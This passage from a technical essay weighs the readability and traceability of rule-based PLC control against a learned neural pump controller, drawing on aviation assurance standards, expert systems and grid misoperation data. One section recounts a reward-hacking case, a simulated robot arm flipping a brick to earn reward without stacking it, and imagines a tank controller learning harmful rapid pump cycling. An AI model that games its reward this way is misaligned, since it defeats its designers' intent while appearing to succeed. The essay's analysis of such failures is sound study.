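Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the missing low-level requirements more to the task than to the network. They argue that engineers turn to deep networks when nobody has managed to break a problem down, as with recognising objects in camera images. If engineers could write low-level requirements for such a function, they could also program it by hand. This is a good defence of a network that recognises pedestrians, since no traceable program exists for it to replace. The argument also applies to Yokkaichi, where operators used to set the valves by hand. It doesn't apply to the tank,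 because the water works already has six rules that do the job, and replacing them with a network would lose their traces.

### Intent for the whole and intent for each part

Under DO-178C, level D software doesn't need low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues use this to argue that a neural network can already meet every objective at that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a level D function from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a computationally heavy algorithm. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing regulations.

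The exemption at level D applies to handwritten code too. Regulators accept low-risk programs that have a stated intent for the program as a whole but no recorded intent for each part.

Defenders of learned controllers can therefore reply that training preserves the intent for the controller as a whole. For the tank network, that intent is in the reward, the requirements for the training data and the acceptance tests. Whoever chose the 10 and the 2 in the reward can explain why, much as the designers of aircraft collision avoidance can explain their cost weights. The reward is more explicit than the six rules in one respect, because it specifies how much money the water works would spend to avoid an extra start, which the rules leave out.

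A reward can, however, be a poor statement of its designers' intention. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind described training a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which is one brick's height above the table when the brick is stacked. Instead of stacking the brick, the arm learned to earn the reward by turning it upside down, which put the underside at the same height.

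The tank's reward has a similar flaw. It subtracts 2 for every start, so twelve starts within an hour receive the same penalty as twelve spread evenly over a day, even though only the first pattern would overheat the motor. If electricity were cheap for short periods, training might well produce a policy that switches the pump on and off in quick bursts.

Written requirements can be wrong too. If the motor really needed 15 minutes of rest, LLR-3.1 would still specify 600 seconds, every trace would be in order, and the motor would burn out. But several people who understand motors work on the steps between HLR-3 and the code. A programmer who read "maximise the height of the red brick's underside" would probably guess that nobody wanted the brick upside down and would ask, whereas a training algorithm has only the formula.

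Acceptance tests can make up for much of this if people base them on the controller's purpose rather than its reward. The arm would have immediately failed a test of whether the red brick was resting on the blue one, but it would have passed a test of its average reward. For the tank, the engineers could count how often the pump starts within ten minutes of stopping. They could also leave rule 3 on the PLC, where it would remain traceable and override the network.

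It is harder for tests of the whole to find behaviour that nobody asked for. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, try to deal with this in a study that the FAA sponsored, though it doesn't represent FAA policy. Their example is a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. For the sake of the research they assign it to level A. They argue for its safety through three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative to the existing standards:

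- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- Correctness: the system does what the definition says, under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

In a written program, engineers can use traces to list the lines that lack a requirement, such as the August line, and examine them. They can't make such a list for a network, so they have to argue for innocuity, meaning that whatever else the network does is harmless. Suppose electricity prices fall below zero for the first time and the tank network, which was not trained on negative prices, stops the pump and leaves it off. Engineers could not have found this problem beforehand by looking for a line without a requirement. Paul and colleagues rely partly on other components to prevent harm, and place a requirement on the flight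 management system that receives the network's output. Rule-based limits around a learned controller in a plant serve a similar purpose.

### Tracing the data instead

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European aviation regulator EASA proposes "learning assurance" in addition to testing the finished product. This is a planned set of activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with data it has not seen before. Developers trace what went into the model's weights because nobody can trace the weights themselves to a stated intention.

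At the water works, the engineers would first define the conditions in which the network is meant to operate, such as the range of outflows and electricity prices, and link these to the conditions the plant actually faces. They would then write requirements that the data be accurate, representative, of known origin, and traceable from the flow meter through every processing step. They would also keep the training and testing data separate. Some requirements come up only during this work and don't trace to any higher-level requirement. EASA wants developers to document these and pass them to safety assessors. DO-178C has the same rule for "derived" requirements in ordinary software, so even handwritten code doesn't have to trace upwards in every detail.

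Aravantinos and Diehl work out which products of machine learning correspond to those of ordinary software development. For the tank, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Ordinary development | Tank rules | Tank network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level requirements | HLR-3 and others | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | LLR-3.1 and others, and the program's structure | Training data, network architecture and training settings |
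| Source code | The PLC program | A short program and 4,545 weights |
| Tests | Tests that the program must pass | Test data, on which some errors are normal |

They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into named pieces that link the requirements to the data. For the tank, these might be weekday mornings, summer evenings, firefighting and burst mains. Engineers would trace each record to a piece, and each piece to a requirement. Having no records of burst mains would be like having a requirement without code. A batch of records that fitted none of the pieces would be like the August line, and might come from a faulty meter.

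This does much of what a trace is meant to do. But a record of firefighting shows only that the developers wanted the network to learn about firefighting. It may have slightly changed all 4,545 weights without teaching the network to handle a fire. The scheme also assumes supervised learning from a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, the data comes from a simulator and depends on what the half-trained controller tried, so engineers would need to justify the simulator as well.

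Regulators disagree about how much the development process should count. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about too much emphasis on process and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and to show that the model meets them. Neither reviewing the process nor evaluating the model would tie any single weight to an intended purpose.

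An international committee is writing a standard for this, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. The committee's European page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. According to the slides, the first issue covers only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue and plans to publish a separate analysis of the gaps by the end of June 2027.

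EASA has gone further in its guidance, though not yet in its rules. In June, it proposed a new issue of its concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Its first formal rule proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). By September, the agency had not published its responses to the comments on that proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Outside the regulators, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method of building safety arguments to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding.

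If the tank were an aircraft system, a network trained on the operator's logs could fall within the draft standard, while the same network trained by reward would not. Yet designers who train by reward state what they want more explicitly. The logs record what the operator did, but not which actions were sensible and which were habits.

### Rules that leave out their reasons

Many written rules don't contain their own justification, unlike the rules with complete traces that the network has been compared with so far. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on treating serious infections. William Clancey later tried to teach students with those rules, and explained the difficulties in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule prohibits prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason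 is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but the rule omits this. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, but a doctor facing a deadly infection that only tetracycline would cure would need it to see that stained teeth are the lesser harm.

Clancey found other reasons hidden in the order of the conditions. A rule about meningitis in alcoholics first checks whether the patient is over 17. This check has no medical role. The rule's writers included it so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, and it works only if it comes before the question about alcohol. Someone who moved the check while tidying up the rule would break it without noticing. Clancey reported that people who hadn't written the rules found them difficult to modify.

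Traces help less with this than they might seem to. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a trace isn't a structured justification, although it makes engineers think about one. Suppose the water works still has LLR-3.1 but has lost the pump's manual, and it then buys a bigger pump that can start only four times an hour. The maintenance engineer can trace the 600 seconds to LLR-3.1, but she can't learn from the requirement that the figure should now be 900.

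The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that better documents could fully explain a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program relates to the world, and that they can't write all of it down. In one of his examples, a team took over another team's compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) to extend it. The new team had the annotated code, long design documents and the original team's advice, but still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original team immediately saw how to get the same results simply. In another example, programmers who had worked for years on a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, while others with full documentation kept running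 into problems.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild this understanding from documents alone. Two cases from one author's experience do not establish that, and engineers sometimes learn to understand a stranger's program. But his examples suggest that the reasons for each part of a program can be lost when its authors leave, even if they documented it well. A maintenance engineer who inherits such a program may know as little about why a line is there as about why a weight in a learned controller has its value.

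She has a better chance of finding out why the program waits 600 seconds, though. She can ask the pump's manufacturer, or notice that ten minutes fits a limit of six starts an hour. Somebody had a reason for the number, so her guess will be right or wrong. If she asks why a weight in the network is −0.38, the only answer is that training adjusted it to that value to increase the reward. But the network may make it easier to find out what the controller as a whole was meant to do. Its designers had to write the reward down to train it that way, and if the water works kept the file, she can read exactly what they asked for. Whoever wrote the six rules could have worked from a conversation with the operator and left no record of it.

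## Whether anyone reads the rules

People who praise rule-based control because anyone can read it line by line usually have a program as short as the six tank rules in mind. In a working plant, the claim depends on five conditions:

1. The source code, meaning the version that people write and read, still exists.
2. The plant's staff may see it.
3. It matches the program that is running.
4. Somebody within reach can follow it.
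5. Somebody has read it.

A program can meet the first four conditions for twenty years without anyone at the plant learning anything from it. Much of the evidence on all five conditions is indirect, coming from surveys of machine builders, failure statistics for power grids, and researchers' descriptions of the problems their own tools are meant to solve.

### Lost and locked code

Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, write that PLC logic is often decades old and that its source code frequently becomes unavailable. The plant may have lost it, the code may sit inside a proprietary programming tool, or only the compiled version may survive, which a PLC can run but people can't easily read. They offer this as motivation for their work and don't count the plants affected. It is plausible, though, given how long plants run. Vogel-Heuser and Ocker (2022), in *Maintainability and evolvability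 of control software in machine and plant manufacturing*, put the lifetime of automated production systems at up to 30 to 50 years, so a system can outlast several generations of programming tools and most of the people who used them.

Where the code does exist, the supplier may keep it secret, as Lademann and colleagues noted about factory equipment. This also happens with grid inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. People wrote the rules for how an inverter reacts when the voltage suddenly drops, but manufacturers often treat those rules as trade secrets and give grid engineers a compiled simulation model instead. An engineer can simulate a fault and watch how the model responds, but she can't look up the rule that produced the response. She would have to study a compiled neural network the same way, so it makes little difference to her whether the model contains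 written rules or a network.

The manufacturer's engineers can read the inverter's rules, so a contract or regulation could end this kind of opacity. Another response is to keep the code closed and test the model more thoroughly. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, is continuing work on technical requirements for inverter-based equipment. These include model validation, which checks a model's predictions against what the equipment does.

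### Changes that nobody wrote down

Dong, Vogel-Heuser and Neumann (2023), in *Semi-automatic assessment of lack of control code documentation in automated production systems*, quote an example of how code and records come to differ. During the start-up of a production system, the software turns out to have no error handling for a pneumatic cylinder, a piston moved by compressed air. The commissioner, the engineer who has to get the system running, should ask the programmer who wrote the library function for such cylinders to change it. But he is short of time and has no access to the function himself, so he writes the error handling one level higher, in the application that uses the function, and doesn't document it. After enough start-ups like this, many different versions of the software are in use.

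Dong and colleagues report that changes made in the supplier's office often go through rigorous review, while people on site often make changes without feedback from the development department. They don't measure how often archived code differs from running code. An engineer with the right programming tool and the password can often check a single machine by reading the program out of the PLC and comparing it with the archived file. A neural network has a small advantage here because a commissioner can't fix a missing cylinder routine by editing a weight, although he could easily add an undocumented rule around the network.

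The same program can also behave differently on two machines. Chang and Khan compared their software for running PLC programs with an independent open-source compiler. The results differed in 9 of 144 comparisons, always because the compiler converted times to plain numbers in seconds and their software used milliseconds. The PLC standard lets each vendor choose the unit. If the tank program converted the time since the last stop to a plain number and compared it with 600, the motor would rest for ten minutes on one vendor's PLC and for 0.6 seconds on another's. A reader who didn't know the vendor's convention couldn't tell which.

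Finally, code that matches the running program can still be out of date for the plant it controls. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) discusses failures of the software that grid control rooms use to monitor and control the network. When maintenance causes these failures, it is typically because nobody updated the configurations and settings after the system changed. Someone who read those settings would learn what the software does, but might not notice that they describe the grid as it was before the change.

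### Following thousands of diagrams

Engineers often draw control logic as diagrams of connected function blocks, which are ready-made units of code such as PID controllers. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB, notes that a finished system can comprise thousands of diagrams and hundreds of thousands of blocks. At ten minutes each, reading 3,000 diagrams would take an engineer 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

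The logic is more repetitive than one would expect from these numbers. About a dozen control strategies cover more than 95% of typical cases in process control, and an engineer who knows a strategy will soon recognise it wherever it appears. She will probably spend most of her time on the unusual cases and on interlocks between devices in different diagrams.

She also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. Customers usually describe this in prose documents called control narratives, which can run to more than 500 pages. Koziolek and colleagues warn that the narratives may be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete.

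Dong and colleagues surveyed how well descriptions of a system's functions reach the engineers who need them. They advertised an online questionnaire through newsletters and web pages for German-speaking engineers. Of the 322 companies that started it, 146 finished, and 61 of those were machine or plant makers. Only 9% of the 61 reported that software engineers had functional descriptions available when design began. The other answers were:

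| When software engineers get functional descriptions | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| When design begins | 9% |
| Provided at milestones | 25% |
| Often late | 28% |
| Engineer needs to request them | 20% |
| Engineer has to collect details from the customer | 3% |
| Not applicable | 15% |

Nine percent of 61 is only five or six companies. The figure for electrical and mechanical engineers was 13%, so programmers weren't much worse off than their colleagues. The companies that finished the long software questionnaire may also be better organised than the 176 that gave up.

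More importantly, the question was about documents that reach programmers before they write the code, so the answers are indirect evidence about a maintenance engineer who opens the finished program fifteen years later. That engineer may be better off than the programmer was if somebody has since completed the documents, or worse off if the programmer guessed at what was missing and never recorded the guess.

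Programs are also harder to read because companies follow different conventions. Of the surveyed companies, 80% followed in-house programming guidelines, 10% followed those of the industry association PLCopen, and 10% followed none. An engineer who can read one supplier's programs may therefore have to learn new conventions to read another's. In their separate survey of 68 machine and plant makers, Vogel-Heuser and Ocker found that the companies fell below expectations on almost all criteria for software that is easy to maintain and develop further. Both surveys covered companies that build machines, and these companies usually know more about the code than the plant operators who buy the machines.

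### Errors in plain sight

There is little direct evidence on whether anyone has read a given program. Dong and colleagues describe a company whose machines run about 75% reused library code. The company focuses its tests on the other 25%, which engineers write for a particular machine or customer, because it assumes the library code already works. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that most of the program in a new machine depends on checks someone made earlier for other machines.

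The numbers are better for power grids because utilities have to report when their protection goes wrong. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line. Engineers choose each relay's settings (its thresholds and time delays) and sometimes its logic, which combines conditions much as the tank rules do. In a misoperation, the protection disconnects equipment it should have left alone, or acts too slowly or not at all during a fault.

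NERC counted 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations of protection systems in North America in 2024. Wrong settings caused 26% of the misoperations, logic errors 4% and design errors another 4%. Together, these three causes account for about 370 misoperations, or 19 for every thousand operations.

The share varies by region. In western North America, misoperations from wrong settings, logic and design rose from 70 in 2023 to 104 in 2024, almost half of that year's 214, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees reliability there. All 104 involved microprocessor relays, which isn't surprising given how widely utilities now use them. WECC suggests that the unfamiliar configuration of new relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. Its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* again lists wrong settings as the most common cause, with 17 cases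 in the last quarter of 2025. In another US region, relay failures outnumbered wrong settings 29 to 23, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*.

Relay settings are about as readable as rules get, since each one is a named number that an engineer can compare with a calculation. Yet several hundred misoperations a year still come from mistakes that engineers could have found beforehand. Protection isn't getting worse overall, as the North American total for 2024 was the lowest in five years, and so was the western region's misoperation rate.

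WECC recommends stronger peer review and standard procedures for verifying settings, which suggests that at some utilities the second review is missing or rushed. The counts can't confirm this, because a reviewer can also read a wrong setting and approve it. A setting may also have been right when an engineer chose it and become wrong when the grid around it changed. A more detailed analysis may separate these possibilities. In July, Ndusorouwa (2026) reported in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* that a NERC working group planned to publish its first annual study of misoperations by the end of 2026, with a focus on wrong settings and relay failures.

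The same figures are partly favorable to rule-based automation. Once a relay had misbehaved, engineers had a reason to look closely, and in the western region they explained all but 12 of the 214 cases.

### Reading when the need arises

Defenders of rule-based control can say that unread code still has value because somebody can read it when it matters, roughly as the relay engineers did. The maintenance engineer who wants to fit a bigger pump doesn't have to read 3,000 diagrams. She can search for every place where the program sets the pump's speed, read those, and trace the conditions back as far as she needs to. The owner of the tank network can't do a comparable search, because almost any weight can affect the speed.

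This is a good argument, but it assumes that the other four conditions will hold when somebody needs the code. They tend to lapse without anyone noticing until somebody looks for the source file and finds it missing, or learns that the only person who understood it has retired. A plant could check beforehand with little effort. Once a year it could pick a few functions at random, locate their source code, compare it with what the PLCs are running, and ask an engineer who didn't write them to predict what they will do in a few situations. If she can't, the plant's rules are then opaque to it, even if a better-informed reader could understand them.

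Reading the rules on demand also requires a reason to look and enough time. The stray August line in the tank program gives nobody a reason to open the program in March. The maintenance engineer and the accident investigator usually have time to read, but the operator of a tank that is about to overflow does not, so readable rules help some of the people who deal with a controller a good deal and others hardly at all.

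### Cheaper reading with AI

Being able to read old code is more valuable when reading it is easier. Several automation suppliers, including Siemens and Beckhoff, now sell chat assistants that can explain control logic as well as write it. Koziolek and colleagues observed in October 2025 that these tools concentrated on textual programming languages and that nobody had systematically tested them on large projects.

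*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a newer research prototype that is still at an early stage. The assistant can look up a plant's signal lists and existing programs, so an engineer can ask it to explain a piece of code or find conflicts between interlocks. Kersting and Benndorf tried it on a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The signal lists and labels were not enough, and they also had to tell the language model where the disc magazines stood, which way the conveyor moved and what some of the signals meant. This fits Naur's view that documents hold only part of the understanding of a program. It is hard to say how well the assistant explains old programs, because most of the published dialogue concerns new code and Kersting and Benndorf have not yet evaluated the assistant quantitatively.

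Chang and Khan's method works without the source code. Plants commonly log the inputs and outputs of their controllers, and Chang and Khan gave a large language model a compressed summary of such a log and had it write a PLC program that would behave the same way. They ran each attempt on the recorded inputs and sent the mismatches back to the model, with at most three checks per program. Their main test used 47 programs written by other people, with less than seven minutes of recorded operation for each.

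The recovered version reproduced the recording exactly for 43 of the 47 programs. On new random inputs of the same kind, the recovered programs matched the originals in 94% of control cycles on average, compared with only 40% for an older method that builds a state machine from the recording without a language model.

The recovered programs did worse when the inputs were chosen to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault. Average agreement fell to 83%, and one program that had looked perfect fell to 13%. Most errors were in branches of the code that the recording had never exercised. For 31 of the imperfect programs, Chang and Khan then gave the model an additional recording that exercised such branches. Agreement on fresh inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour rose from 80% to 98%.

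Rule 3, the pump's ten-minute rest, shows why the missing branches matter. Normally the level takes hours to fall from 80% to 40%, so the pump rests for longer than ten minutes anyway and the rule has no visible effect. A recovered program without rule 3 could match years of records perfectly. But if the water works installed it, the motor would be unprotected when a faulty sensor made the pump stop and start every few seconds. To record rule 3 in action, somebody would have to create that situation. This was easy for Chang and Khan, who ran their programs on an ordinary computer, but a water works would hesitate to do it to a pump that supplies a town.

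They also tested the method on records from a water-treatment test rig, in which real industrial controllers run a simulated plant. The model recovered rules for a pump and a valve from 24 hours of data. These rules matched 64 hours of unseen data almost perfectly (R² of 0.995 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match). They also helped expose a staged attack that manipulated the pump. An alarm based on the difference between the recovered rules and the pump's actual commands caught it with 12 false alarms, whereas an alarm based on a fixed normal range produced 489.

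These are impressive results for small programs. But the 47 include a traffic light and a pulse generator, and 30 of them share a common skeleton, so they are far from representative of a plant with thousands of diagrams. Even a perfect recovery would restore only what the program does, not the original comments or any reasons they gave.

AI can also help people check old code without reading all of it. The 30 similar programs came with 275 properties that their authors expected them to have. When Chang and Khan tested the original programs, which had already been public and readable, two of the properties failed. In one case, a user could set a "high-high" limit below the "high" limit it was supposed to exceed.

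Such tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input, for instance that the pump is off whenever the level reading is above 95%. An engineer could rely on the proof without reading the program, but somebody has to think of the right property first. The August line would satisfy the 95% property, because it raises the stopping level only to 90%.

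Some plants may find it cheaper to replace old logic than to read it. Koziolek and colleagues built a system that turns control narratives into new diagrams. It made 98.6% of the connections correctly in 65 test cases, and they estimate that it could save 94% to 96% of the labour. But the new logic would contain only what the narrative describes. If the commissioner's fix for the pneumatic cylinder was never added to the narrative, the replacement would lack it, and somebody would have to discover the problem again.

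Recovery from records doesn't have that weakness, provided that the cylinder failed at least once while the plant was recording. It works from what the machine did, so it can pick up undocumented changes, and it doesn't require the supplier to unlock anything. It also doesn't require the original controller to be written by people, so an engineer could give it the tank network's inputs and outputs and ask for a readable program that does the same. Chang and Khan tried only PLC programs, whose timers and thresholds fit into a short text, and the network's behaviour might not. If it did, rules would lose some of their readability advantage over networks, because a plant could get a readable version of either.

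## Whether behaviour can be explained part by part

Even with the source code and enough time, an engineer has to read a program one piece at a time. This helps her only if she can explain the whole program from what she learned about the pieces. Decomposition means explaining a whole from parts that a person can understand separately, and it can fail in two ways. She may be unable to say what a part does without knowing the others, or she may understand every part and still not see what they do together.

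Each of the six tank rules fits in a sentence, but together they can produce behaviour that no single rule describes. Suppose the pump is refilling the tank, the level has reached 62%, and the sensor gives an impossible reading for a tenth of a second. Rule 1 stops the pump. The next reading is normal, but rule 3 keeps the pump off for ten minutes. After that, rule 6 leaves the pump as it is, so it stays off until the level drops below 40%. The glitch has cancelled the rest of the refill. Each rule worked as written, and a reader has to follow several of them through time to find this behaviour.

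### How rules come to depend on each other

Rule 4 runs the pump at full speed when the level is below 40%, but only if none of rules 1 to 3 applies first. Its full condition is that the sensor reading is possible, the pump hasn't stopped in the last ten minutes, and the level is below 40%. Davis and King call such an unstated dependence on earlier rules "implicit context" in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*.

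Davis and King's chapter, which grew out of a 1977 article, is about production systems, programs made of if-then rules that communicate only through a shared store of data. No rule calls another, so a programmer can add or delete one without rewriting the rest. Davis and King consider this design strongly modular, but they also identify it as the main reason the behaviour of such systems is hard to analyse. They compare two programs that add single-digit numbers by counting upwards. The ordinary program has five short lines, and the last sends the computer back to the second, so the loop is easy to see. The production system starts with five rules, none of which mentions a loop. The loop arises because the rules keep changing the shared data in ways that trigger them again. The rules also store their results as new rules, so the program has twelve rules after working out 4 + 2.

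In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1980s paper that went online much later, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) distinguish two properties that people had called modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if someone can add or remove one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if the others also remain valid after the change. A rule that parallel lines never meet has both properties, because no further fact about the lines can make it false.

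Rules that deal with uncertainty usually have only the first of these properties. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine someone holding one of two urns, the first with one white ball and two black ones, the second with two white and one black. The person draws two balls without putting any back, and the second is black. If the first ball was also black, the urn must be the first one. If the first ball was white, the second draw only makes the first urn somewhat more likely. The correct amount in a rule such as "if the ball is black, raise your confidence in the first urn by this much" therefore depends on which other rules have already applied.

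The tank rules involve no probabilities, but they still differ from the theorem about parallel lines, which stays true whatever else someone writes down. A rule's command to a pump lasts only until another rule overrides it. For example, deleting rule 3 would change when the pump starts, even though the text of rule 4 would stay the same.

In larger PLC programs, much of the dependence between parts runs through global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. The stray August line from the earlier example sets the global variable `stop_level` to 90, and the code that stops the pump, perhaps fifty pages away, compares the level with `stop_level`. An engineer who reads only that code can't tell that the date affects when the pump stops. Fischer, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Configurable Conformance Checks of PLC Software with Company-specific Guidelines*,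 warn that global variables create hidden dependencies between modules. Neumann, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues, in *Formalization of Design Patterns and Their Automatic Identification in PLC Software*, describe a pattern called the cuckoo, in which two modules exchange data through global variables although neither calls the other. A diagram of calls would show no link between them.

Blocks of code can also depend on the order in which they run. Suppose that in every scan, one block clears a request flag, a second then starts the pump if the flag is set, and a third then sets the flag if the control room is asking for water. The first block always clears the request before the second checks it, so the request never starts the pump. Moving the third block above the second fixes the fault without changing the code inside any block.

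Some of the coupling comes from the plant. Neumann and colleagues observe that continuous processes, such as those in chemical plants, create strong dependencies that hinder modular software, while logistics systems have well-defined interfaces between their stages. A conveyor's job ends when it passes a box to the next conveyor, but heating one part of a distillation tower affects the rest. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written PLC programs, grades difficulty by coupling. Easy tasks have dependencies within one basic function, medium ones between the functions of one job, and hard ones between independent jobs that share resources, space or the state of the plant. Three of the four reviewers found this a generally appropriate measure of how complex the control is.

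### Counting paths

If the parts of a program can affect each other in any combination, the only way to be sure how the whole program behaves is to try every combination. Each independent if-then branch doubles the number of paths, or possible routes through the program, so n branches give 2ⁿ paths.

| Independent branches | Paths | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
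| 20 | about 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36.5 million years |

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, build a philosophical argument on this growth. They estimate that real programs have about one two-way branch per ten lines, which gives a 300-line program 2³⁰ paths. They argue that nobody can establish how errors are distributed in a longer program, because sampling a few paths supports no reliable inference about the others and testing every path takes too long. A 1,000-line program has about 10³⁰ paths, and testing one per second would take about 10¹³ times the age of the universe. (They round 2³⁰ down to 10⁸, which is ten times too low, but correcting this strengthens their argument.) Their subject is scientific software, but PLC programs branch too, and many are far longer than 300 lines.

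The count overstates the problem for well-structured programs. The tank program has five conditions and a final "otherwise". Five independent branches would give 2⁵ = 32 paths, but the program applies only the first rule whose condition holds, so there are only six possible paths per scan. If 30 branches don't influence each other, a tester can check each one both ways in 60 tests. If she suspects that any two might interact, she can check four combinations for each of the 435 pairs, or 1,740 cases. The billion paths matter only when she can't rule out interactions among many branches at once. Good engineers therefore work to keep parts separate, and Symons and Horner note that typical pacemaker software has very few paths by design.

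Model checking is another way to avoid the problem. It represents many paths with one logical formula and searches for a violation of a stated property, instead of running the paths one at a time. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies the technique to ladder diagrams, a PLC notation that resembles electrical circuits. Symons and Horner argue that model checking assumes the software matches a well-behaved model, and that checking that it does can, in general, take as long as testing every path. Their 2019 paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, extends the argument to verification as a whole.

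The lack of a method that succeeds on every possible program doesn't stop an engineer from proving that this pump is off above 95%. PLC programs are also easier to analyse than most software, because each scan has to finish within a fixed time. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts Symons and Horner's main argument but doubts that the limitation sets software apart, because scientists who test physical systems without software face similar ones. A bigger worry for a plant is that its behaviour depends on the physical process as well as the program. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) points out that methods which include the physical process often simplify the PLC program so much that they leave out function blocks and structured control flow, which are common in real programs.

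### A rule base that outgrew its maintainers

The best-known record of what happens when a rule base grows comes from R1, an expert system later called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check customers' computer orders, add missing components and decide where each part went in the cabinets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from if-then rules, partly because new rules were supposed to be easy to add.

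DEC received the system in 1980 with about 750 rules. According to *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, one of DEC's AI staff, the maintenance group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. By then the system had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500 and then 6,200. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON still performed satisfactorily after seven years but was becoming increasingly hard to change. About half of its rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

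Much of this burden had little to do with how rules interact. DEC kept changing its products, so any program that described them would have needed constant work, and the first maintainers also had to learn an unfamiliar programming language. But another cause bears more directly on whether behaviour can be explained part by part. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) reports that large rule bases usually don't specify what each rule is for. A maintainer could read a rule's condition and action and still not know what part it played in configuring a computer. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the project grouped the rules into modules in which different people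 could specialise.

XCON was hard to understand as a whole, even though its thousands of rules were readable. Maintainers could make it somewhat easier to understand by sorting the rules by topic, because the rules were about things like cabinets and cables. Nobody knows how to sort the tank network's 4,545 weights by topic from reading them.

### Units that share their work

The network's output can be split exactly into parts, but each part is hard to explain on its own. The output is the sum of 64 contributions, one from each unit in the second hidden layer, plus an offset. When the network sets the pump to 37%, an engineer can list all 64 contributions and check that they and the offset add up to exactly 37. One unit might add 9 points and another subtract 6. But to say what the unit that added 9 points responds to, she has to look at the 64 units in the first hidden layer, each of which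 mixes the tank level, the outflow, the pump speed and the price.

It would help if each unit had one job, such as detecting rising demand. Training doesn't aim for this, since it adjusts the weights only to improve the output. The network may instead spread one feature over many units and use each unit for several features. Here is how two units can represent three features, each as a pair of activations:

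- Demand is rising: (1, 0)
- Electricity is expensive: (−0.5, 0.87)
- The tank is low: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair and adds the results. If only demand is rising, the check for rising demand gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a unit that sets negative values to zero will remove. The scheme works even though neither unit stands for any one feature, but it works less well when features coincide. If demand rises while electricity is expensive, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each condition gives only 0.5. The network reacts to both conditions at half strength, which nobody could have predicted by studying either one alone.

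Researchers call this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial features and found superposition when features seldom occurred together. The tank network has 64 units per layer for only four inputs, so it has less need to share units in this way. It could still spread a feature over twenty units because nothing in training discourages that.

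An engineer can test what one unit in a learned controller does by switching it off and seeing what changes. This can mislead if two units do the same job, because switching off either may have no visible effect, and the engineer could conclude that neither matters. The same problem arises in plants where two interlocks protect the same pump, but there the drawings usually show both.

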